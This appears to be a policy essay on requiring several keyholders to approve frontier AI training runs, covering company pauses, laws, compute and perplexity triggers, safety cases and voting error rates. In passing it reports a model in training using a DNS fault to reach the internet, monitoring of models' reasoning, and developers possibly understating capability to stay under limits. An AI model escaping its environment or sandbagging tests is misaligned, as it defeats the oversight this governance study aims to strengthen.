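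OpenAI's August 18 announcement does not identify the person or committee that made these decisions. Chief scientist Jakob Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, spoke to reporters about them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This shows that research leaders were involved, but not who made the final decision. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and there is no sign that anyone outside the company had to agree.

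Staff on call now have some of the power to stop a run. When OpenAI's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity without waiting for the chief executive. A company can delegate stopping more easily than starting, because a mistaken pause usually wastes some hours of computing. A multi-key scheme could likewise require several people to start a run but let one person interrupt it.

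The September pause began with a smaller breach. On September 20, a model in training used a faulty setting in the domain name system, which translates web names into numerical addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1.

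The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has since described a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. This should halt reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's output. Pre-training would probably need a different switch because it doesn't depend on that output.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of the company's next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and more work on its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that more than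 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects in the meantime.

Amodei also decides, at least in part, when the delay ends. He wrote that "we will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, as quoted in Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Under Anthropic's policy, "we" would normally mean him and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board presumably could object, but the policy does not require its approval for the run to begin unless Anthropic invokes the argument about competitors.

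On the same day, Anthropic also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Business Standard describes the wait as experimental and as a company measure, so Anthropic can shorten or drop it. Amodei proposed a longer initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for such work. A waiting period gives researchers time to examine a model, but the terms reported so far don't require anyone to sign off before it ends.

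These episodes are good evidence that a developer can interrupt expensive training when its leaders want to, but they don't show what happens when the leaders want to continue. In these cases, no board, adviser or outsider publicly stopped a run that the chief executive wanted to continue.

Companies face strong pressure not to pause. In a November 30 essay, OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A chief executive who pauses voluntarily today might not do so when a rival is three weeks ahead.

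### Directors, evaluators and auditors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest existing candidate for a second keyholder at that company. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chairs the committee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general recorded that the committee could require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. This veto applies only to releases. To stop a training run, the committee would have to rely on its access to information and on the board's general power to reverse management. OpenAI could make the committee a second keyholder by requiring its approval before the company's largest training runs.

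Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before either company released them. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (New York Times, 2024) reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test before the board's review. It could run the test without approval because it already had the model and its computers did not check for the board's consent. The board reviewed deployment, so it would not have been a check on training, and it is unclear whether it still exists.

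Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit them, according to *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. They could notice a dangerous run that a board would never hear about. But in Amodei's legislative proposal, as Mathur describes it, evaluators assess a company's safety practices and regulators have the power to block training. An evaluator who objects to a run can therefore warn people but cannot stop it.

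Anthropic's external reviewers are in much the same position, and the executives do not have to wait for them before deciding. The reviewers read the Risk Reports with very few redactions and publish comments, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. A full review is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

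The rules for choosing these reviewers would nonetheless suit keyholders. A reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers must have no close personal ties to anyone there, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work for AI companies. The Trust must approve the choice. These conditions address the problem of auditors approving a run to keep a client, though Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organizations do this kind of review yet.

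The accord that Donald Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own controls, but the company can keep training after a critical report. The board committee could be a stronger check because directors can overrule a chief executive, but only if the company gives the committee authority over training.

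### What governments can compel

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get state approval before starting a training run. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation counted Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law and argued that no law yet required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

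SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. If a large developer breaks its published framework, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, roughly the cost of renting 100,000 chips for five hours. The developer can avoid a violation by changing the framework first, provided it publishes the new version and explains the change.

The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in the process. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, which can happen before the run is finished. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce serious risks, test the models against attacks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can demand measures to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. These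 powers are considerable, but they depend on access to that market, so they would give the Commission little power over a model that a company trained in the United States and used only internally.

In June 2026, the American federal government held up the release of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without a licensing law. Whether similar pressure would stop a training run is untested. A release is public and easy to delay, but officials may not know that a run has begun, because the federal rule that required very large runs to be reported ended in January 2025.

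Amodei's November proposal would require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training or internal use if they found the risks unacceptable. He was still asking for these powers at the end of November, which suggests that no American regulator had them. Even if Congress granted them, a power to block would be weaker than a requirement that the regulator approve a run before it starts, because a run could proceed whenever an understaffed or slow regulator failed to act.

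## Which training decisions would need approval, and what must keyholders know?

A rule that blocks training until keyholders sign has to define which training it covers. If the definition is too broad, keyholders will get so many requests for routine experiments that they stop reading them carefully. If it is too narrow, a developer can build a dangerous model without asking anyone. The rule could apply when a training run exceeds a certain amount of computation, when a model shows dangerous abilities in tests, or when a developer adopts a new training method or uses one model to help build the next.

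### Computation as a trigger

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act relies on this. Companies reserve chips long in advance, so they know before training is complete whether a model will cross the Act's threshold.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Lawmakers designed this threshold to pick out models for closer attention. A developer who crosses it takes on extra duties but doesn't need permission to continue. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to be above the threshold at the end of 2024.

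In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a limit a hundred times higher, 10²⁷ FLOP. Training above this limit would be illegal until governments agreed internationally to lift it. Below it, developers would register every run over 10²⁵ FLOP. A national authority would also have to approve the safety and security plan for any system that combined strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. This last requirement is the closest to multi-party authorization, although Aguirre gives the decision to a single authority. Keyholders would have nothing to decide about training that is banned outright, whether by Aguirre's limit or by the bill that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders support. That bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

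A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second if training used 40% of its capacity. It would pass the EU line in less than three days, 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days and Aguirre's limit in about 289 days. If keyholders had to approve everything above the EU line, they would have to approve any job that occupied the cluster for three days. With a line at 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer could run experiments of up to four weeks without approval.

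Any fixed computation threshold goes out of date. Training computation for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, or tenfold in 20 months. A threshold that only the largest runs cross today will soon cover much more ordinary runs. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation and stay below the threshold. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if the evidence of safety were strong enough.

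### Four ways around a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways for a developer to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. One is fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. A company could train a model with compute just below the threshold, then fine-tune it on general data until it matched a model trained above the threshold. The EU counts fine-tuning towards the compute total, but the American executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025, was unclear about whether it counted.

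Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because a great many people do it and it typically uses less than 1% of the original computation. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it exceeds 15% of that computation. They base this figure on published scaling results, in which a model's prediction error falls slowly as computation grows. They treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest that clearly stands out from random variation. A fall of that size takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the computation, or 14.4% more.

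This calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as efficiently as more pre-training would, but it can be far more efficient. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. Reinforcement learning has also become a major undertaking. It would be simpler for keyholders to count all the computation a frontier developer spends on its own models and exempt outsiders who make small changes to published ones.

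Developers can also reuse larger models. In knowledge distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they want regulators to adjust for the savings. A distilled model that used 10²⁵ FLOP could then count as 10²⁶. Aguirre would add the teacher's training computation to the student's. If the teacher had used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the same student would count as 5.1×10²⁶. His method is harder to evade, but it would also cover small, weak students of a large teacher.

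A third technique is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting a large model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this cuts training compute by 20% to 76%. At the top of that range, a model that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP would need 2.4×10²⁵.

The last technique is to use more computation at inference, when the model is answering questions. A model can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference computation can typically make up for training with about 100 times less computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then match one trained with 10²⁶, though each answer would cost far more. Keyholders who approve training runs cannot prevent this, because the developer decides after training how much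 computation to use on each answer. Aguirre therefore proposes a separate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, which is what 250,000 of the chips in the example would deliver at 40% utilization.

A compute threshold would miss some dangerous models even if all four loopholes were closed. Sastry and colleagues warn that a narrow model, such as one built for military use, could pose a major risk even if training it took little computation.

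### Capability, method and successor-building

A trigger based on measured capability would avoid most of these problems, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how the developer built it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. But nobody can test a model until it exists, so before a run starts, keyholders can only look at test results for earlier models. Capability tests are more useful for deciding whether to continue a run already under way.

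Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. A keyholder who had seen only the original test results would have had no warning of these failures.

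A new training method warrants review because developers predict a model's performance from earlier runs, and those predictions may not hold when the method changes. But almost every run changes something, so a rule covering every new method would apply to nearly all of them. A workable rule would require approval when small experiments show that a method reaches the same performance with, say, a third of the usual computation. This would also cover some of the efficiency gains that let developers train more capable models without crossing a compute threshold.

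Under Amodei's November proposal, using a model to build its successor would trigger a 60-to-90-day waiting period. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In a multi-key version, the wait would have no automatic end date, and the model could start work on its successors only when enough keyholders had signed.

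This trigger is difficult to apply because models already help to build other models. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If any such help required approval, keyholders would have to review most of a company's research. They could manage a single decision for each new frontier model, on whether that model may do this kind of work at all.

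These triggers work best together. A compute threshold can determine which runs keyholders see at the start, and the use of a new method can bring in runs below that threshold. Test results can then determine how closely keyholders supervise a run, and each new model would need separate permission to work on its successors.

### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen before, with lower values being better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming this is the natural logarithm, GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between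 2.7 equally likely tokens.

Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers not cross an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models.

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing and why. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking that reasoning for misbehaviour can be much more effective than checking only actions and answers. But OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Pachocki gives a successor to this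 kind of monitoring as an example of a milestone.

Perplexity has advantages over a FLOP count. It captures the effects of better algorithms and model expansion because it measures the result of training instead of the computation used. Developers can also measure it repeatedly during a run, which would suit approval in stages.

Perplexity would still be a poor trigger on its own. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

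Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently and tests on different data. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. If a limit depended on the score, developers would have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, for instance by training less on the kind of text in the test. An independent body would need to choose the test data and keep it secret.

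Pachocki's proposal also sets no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Keyholders could verify the milestone, but only after somebody had written a standard for them to apply.

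### One approval or ten

OpenAI's figures illustrate why approving a run in advance is difficult. Developers can forecast a model's prediction error fairly well from smaller runs, but they cannot reliably forecast which abilities the model will have. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A keyholder who signs only once, before training, is therefore relying on a forecast of the model's abilities, which are the hardest thing to predict.

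A single approval is quick and lets the developer commit hundreds of millions of dollars without worrying that someone will change their mind halfway. It also forces a decision when refusing would waste the least money. Approval in stages gives keyholders evidence from the model itself and limits the damage from a mistaken or stolen approval, because each approval covers only part of the run.

At 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on the cluster described above would last about 145 days. If it were divided into ten equal stages, the keyholders would have to make a decision about every two weeks, and each stage would use 5×10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, the whole run would cost about $690 million. If the chips sat idle for one day at each of the nine decisions after the start, this would add about $43 million, or 6%.

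The developer could avoid most of this delay by saving a copy of the model a few days before each stage ended. Evaluators would test the copy while training continued, and the keyholders would decide before the current approval ran out. But a copy from the middle of pre-training may perform worse in tests than the finished model, because the developer hasn't yet trained it to follow instructions or use tools. Evaluators would need time to give it some of that training first, or they would underestimate the model's abilities.

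Ten equal stages are probably not the best schedule, because the second stage doubles the total computation while the tenth adds only 11%. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that each of the last three stages would add too little computation to produce a clearly detectable improvement. Keyholders could instead decide each time the total doubled. If the first check came after a sixteenth of the run, they would meet at the start and then on about days 9, 18, 36 and 72. This schedule needs five decisions instead of ten and puts a larger share of them early, when the model is changing fastest and the developer has spent least. The gap after day 72 is long, so a shorter security check every few weeks would still make sense.

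Late decisions also put more pressure on keyholders, because a refusal looks like a waste of the money already spent, which is about $625 million by the end of the ninth of ten stages. The developer can avoid that waste by saving the model and resuming once it has fixed the problem. Keyholders should therefore be able to hold a run for a stated reason, rather than only approve or end it.

Stages can also be separate runs of increasing size. In August 2026, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest one, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A first stage with 1% of the computation would take the example cluster only a day and a half, although a small model may not show the dangers of a large one.

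### Safety cases and the keyholders' file

At each decision, keyholders need an argument that it is safe to continue, not just test scores. Engineers in safety-critical industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of deployment, so a safety case for training needs a different main claim, that the next stage of training will not itself cause serious harm, even before the model is released.

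A developer might support that claim by arguing that the model lacks the skills to do serious damage, with test results as evidence. If the model has those skills, the developer would have to show that it cannot escape its isolated environment and that thieves cannot copy it. The evidence might include reports from experts who tried to break through the defences, and the share of planted breaches that the monitoring software detected. The keyholder should look for the weakest step in the argument. For example, if the monitoring caught 99% of planted breaches, they should ask what would happen in the remaining 1%.

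In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a sensible place to start because models often run code and use tools during it, so they can affect other computer systems before release. During pre-training, the model only predicts text. But it could be stolen at either stage, and Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run partly to improve protection against theft. A multi-key rule would therefore need to require a safety case for large pre-training runs too, although it could be shorter.

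Much of the other information that keyholders need already exists inside the company. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what they could disclose before training, including the dates, computation, data, expected capabilities, location, security measures and testing plans. This list could be organized into a four-part file for keyholders and updated at every stage.

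| | Before the run starts | Before each later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run plan | Code, data, method, chips, location, dates, maximum FLOP and expected capabilities | Computation used so far, any changes to the plan, and what the next stage adds |
| Evaluation results | Tests of the previous model and of small trial runs; who will test the new model and for how long | Tests of the latest saved copy, compared with the forecast; any misbehaviour during training |
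| Security status | Protection against theft, staff access, and isolation of the training environment | New breaches, unrepaired weaknesses, and whether protection is still adequate for the model's abilities |
| Stopping conditions | Test scores and events that will halt the run, and who can halt it | Whether any condition has been met, and any request to change one |

Belfield points out that these facts can be checked against each other. Suppose a developer reserves the example cluster for 145 days but declares a run of only 10²⁶ FLOP, which the cluster could finish in 29 days. Either the chips will run at 8% of their capacity, which would be surprisingly low, or the developer plans to use them for something else. A keyholder should ask the developer which is true before signing.

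The developer should set stopping conditions before the run starts, when nobody knows which ones will prove inconvenient. If a model later reaches a score that was supposed to halt training, the developer may argue, perhaps correctly, that the test was badly designed. The keyholders should decide whether it was, and the original condition should apply until they do.

Even a complete file leaves keyholders uncertain about what a model will be able to do. Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible and wants companies to watch for surprises during training. Keyholders can allow for this by asking whether the safeguards would still hold if the model turned out much more capable than expected. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how developers build, test and protect their models. If he is right, keyholders should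 be willing to approve a large run with strong safeguards and refuse a smaller run with weak ones.

### Informed approval and trade secrets

The more keyholders know about a run, the more they could leak. Belfield notes that a run's planned dates and computation could help competitors estimate a company's costs and release schedule. Companies are especially protective of their training data, because exclusive data can be a competitive advantage. Disclosure might also reveal that the data includes copyrighted material, which would help people who want to sue. But the contents of the data also matter for safety, since a model that learns from biological sequence data may acquire dangerous biological skills.

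Belfield proposes publishing some information and giving the rest only to trusted bodies, such as the company's home government. The public might learn that a company considers its security adequate, while officials see the actual measures. He thinks sharing secrets with a government should not raise competition concerns, but sharing them privately among rivals might. This is a reason not to give keys to competing developers unless a third party or a government handles the sensitive parts of the file.

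Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle reduce the conflict. A developer might prove that a run stayed below 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or that its training data contained no genetic sequences from a prohibited list, without revealing the code or data. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms he reviewed. He notes that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain currently rely on companies' self-reported figures.

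Better cryptography would solve only part of the problem. A cryptographic proof could show that a model scored 40% on an agreed test of hacking skills, but not that the test covered the skills that matter. Keyholders also have to judge whether a safety case is convincing, which requires someone to read it. Until the technology matures, embedded evaluators could inspect the confidential material inside the company and report to the keyholders. The keyholders would then depend on the evaluators' competence and honesty, so they should be able to question them without the developer present.

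## How many keyholders should there be, and who could block a run?

Even keyholders who have read the whole file and questioned the evaluators will sometimes approve a dangerous run or refuse a safe one. The number of signatures required largely determines which mistake is more common.

### The optimist's choice and the pessimist's veto

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, partly to hunt them. Many other people could have done the same but had not. It took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm for them to become the country's most reviled pest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the action will happen if the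 most optimistic of them favours it.

Suppose N people independently consider a harmful action, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five people who each err 10% of the time, that is 41%. The group acts too often, even though nobody in it is selfish or biased towards acting, because only the highest estimate matters, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high.

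AI developers are in a similar position. If five companies each decide alone whether a new kind of training run is safe, and each chief executive is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one company starts a dangerous run. A multi-key rule at one company would reduce only that company's part of the risk.

One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In a worked example by Bostrom and colleagues, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. On a scale where 1 is the typical size of an error, each person should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 if two people can act, and at least 1 if four can. But this works only if people know how many others face the same choice and expect them to be equally careful. A majority vote is simpler, and in the same five-person model it did almost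 as well as people who knew the true value.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest belief that the resolution would do harm. A training rule that requires every keyholder's signature would therefore replace a bias towards starting runs with a bias towards refusing them.

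### Error rates for different thresholds

A k-of-n threshold below unanimity can reduce both kinds of mistake. If each of n keyholders has a probability p of approving a dangerous run, the chance that at least k of them approve it is

P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders from n. For three of five keyholders who each err 10% of the time, the terms are 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² for exactly three wrong approvals, 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 for four, and 0.1⁵ for five. They add up to 0.00856, or 0.86%.

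A safe run fails to get k signatures when at least n − k + 1 keyholders wrongly refuse. The same formula gives the probability of this if the sum starts at n − k + 1 and p is the chance that a keyholder wrongly refuses. The table assumes a 10% chance for each kind of error.

| Rule | Dangerous run approved | Safe run refused |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
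| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Adding a second keyholder with a veto makes wrongful approval a tenth as likely but wrongful refusal nearly twice as likely. Requiring approval from three of five keyholders makes both mistakes less than a tenth as likely as with one keyholder.

These figures depend on the keyholders making independent mistakes, and people who read the same file and share the same assumptions will often be wrong together. The figures also depend on competence. Five keyholders who each err 30% of the time would approve 16% of dangerous runs under a three-of-five rule, so a single keyholder who errs 10% of the time would do better. The 10% is only an illustration, because there is no record of past approvals to measure the real rate from.

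### When a wrongful approval costs more than a delay

The three-of-five rule gives the two mistakes equal weight, but one can cost far more than the other. Suppose one request in 100 is for a dangerous run that would cause $300 billion in damage, which is within the range OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent. Suppose also that wrongly refusing a safe run idles the 100,000-chip cluster for a week, at $4.8 million a day, or $33.6 million in all.

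With one keyholder, the expected cost of mistakes is about $303 million per request. It falls to $26 million under three-of-five and $4 million under four-of-five, then rises to $14 million under five-of-five, because the fifth signature prevents very few more disasters but blocks many more safe runs. With these assumptions, four-of-five is the cheapest of the five-person rules if a dangerous run would cause between about $30 billion and $2.4 trillion in damage. Three signatures are better below that range, and five are better above it.

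Someone who thinks a bad run could kill most of humanity will put the damage far above $2.4 trillion and may want unanimity. Adding keyholders is another way to lower the risk. A five-of-seven rule would wrongly approve 0.018% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuse 2.6% of safe ones, both lower than under four-of-five. The difficulty is finding seven competent, independent people.

Keyholders may also behave differently once they know the rule. Under unanimity, a refusal changes the outcome only if everyone else has approved, and their approval is evidence that the run is safer than it looks to the person refusing. The reasoning of Bostrom and colleagues suggests that a keyholder with a veto should need stronger doubts before using it. That would reduce mistaken refusals, but it would also weaken the protection unanimity appears to offer. If everyone discounts their own doubts because the others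 have signed, a dangerous run may get all five signatures.

### Choosing the keyholders

The formula treats keyholders as interchangeable, but the likely candidates differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and who can dismiss them.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the run | Incentives | Who can usually remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Broad, though often from staff summaries | Gains from a successful model and takes the blame for falling behind | The board |
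| Head of safety | Detailed, with direct access to tests and staff | Wants to prevent accidents, but may own shares and needs management's goodwill | The chief executive |
| Independent board member | Mostly what management reports | Has duties to the company and less to gain from any single model | Shareholders or other directors |
| Outside auditor | Detailed if given an employee's access | Wants a good reputation, but may also want more work from the developer | The developer, unless someone else appoints the auditor |
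| Home government | Whatever the law lets it demand, if it has staff who can interpret it | Fears blame for a disaster, but may want to stay ahead of other countries | Voters or political leaders |
| Foreign state | Probably the least, because of secrecy | Would share in the harm from a disaster, but may gain from slowing a rival | Nobody in the developer's country |

A chief executive is a poor choice of keyholder because the request normally comes from their own company. If the chief executive always signs, a three-of-five rule needs only two signatures from the other four keyholders, and the chance of a wrongful approval rises from 0.86% to 5.2%. If the head of safety always signs too, only one more signature is needed and the chance rises to 27%, which is worse than relying on a single honest keyholder. Leaving out the chief executive removes little protection, since a company is unlikely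 to start a frontier run that its chief executive opposes.

A foreign rival may have the opposite bias. If one of five keyholders always refuses, a three-of-five rule blocks 5.2% of safe runs instead of 0.86%, which a developer could probably tolerate. A five-of-five rule would block every run.

A rival keyholder might be less likely to block a developer's runs unreasonably if the developer could block its runs in return. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two imaginary organisations, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute, that each have some control over how the other uses a new AI technology. If Beta blocked every request from Alpha, Alpha could do the same to Beta. But the two might instead agree to approve everything, so rivals who exchange keys would still need another keyholder who is not a competitor.

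Giving keys only to people who could carry out the run would also bias the panel. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out a project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. In AI, researchers who think frontier models are too dangerous are less likely to work for the companies that build them, so a panel of company experts would underrepresent their view. There is also a moral argument for including people who have no part in the project but would bear its consequences, and a government key would represent them only imperfectly.

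The same paper considers excluding anyone who would ignore an unfavourable vote. In its example, five countries vote on a project to cool the climate, and one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. That country would influence what the others do without giving up any of its own freedom. Similarly, a state that keeps a large cluster outside an agreement should not have a key to everyone else's clusters.

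A reasonable national panel might have five keyholders: the head of safety, an independent director, an auditor the developer did not appoint, a regulator and an outside scientist with a fixed term. If a run needed four signatures, at least two would have to come from outside the company.

### What happens when keyholders disagree

When a run needs approval from k of n keyholders, its supporters have to persuade k of them, and n − k + 1 refusals stop it. In a four-of-five scheme, two keyholders can block a run together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts a state's blocking share at n − k votes, but this is one too few, because the remaining states would still have k votes between them.

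Suppose five states issue licences for AI chips. If a chip needs all five licences, any one state can shut it down. If one licence is enough, the chip stops only when all five states refuse. The study suggests the second arrangement as a protection against abuse, since a government could not disable a rival's chips unless every other licensing state agreed. This partly answers the objection that many states would not accept one party having so much leverage over them, which Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disabling. As a check on dangerous training, however, the arrangement is a one-of-five rule, with the same 41% error rate as five companies deciding alone.

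Unanimity can also make a system more permissive. In the study's basic design for a shared rulebook, every state on the panel must sign a new rule, so any one of them can block a proposed restriction. The study acknowledges that the most risk-tolerant state would then largely set the level of risk for everyone. If every state must instead approve each run, the most cautious state largely sets that level.

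A scheme can use different defaults for runs of different sizes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A multi-key version could let monitored runs proceed unless several keyholders objected, and require keyholders to sign in advance for anything larger.

An outcome between approval and refusal also helps. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a decision rule for changes to systems run by AI agents. The rule rejects a change if any evaluator with a veto objects or if enough of the others do. It approves a change that has enough support and no blocking objection, and escalates anything else. Applied to training, the rule might require three approvals out of five, treat two refusals as a rejection and give the regulator a veto. A request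 with two approvals, one refusal from the auditor and two keyholders absent would then go to further review, because an absence would count as neither approval nor refusal.

### Absence, expiry and emergencies

If each keyholder is unreachable 5% of the time, a five-of-five rule will stall on 23% of requests because at least one keyholder is missing. A four-of-five rule will stall for lack of keyholders on 2.3% of requests, and a three-of-five rule on only 0.12%. Absences also make approval harder when enough keyholders remain to vote. If two members of a three-of-five panel are away, the other three must all agree, and the chance of refusing a safe run rises from 0.86% to 27%.

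Named deputies would solve most of this problem. If a keyholder didn't answer within, say, 48 hours, the request would pass to the deputy, who should already have access to the file. Keyholders should also have to give reasons for a refusal, so that nobody can block a run by not replying.

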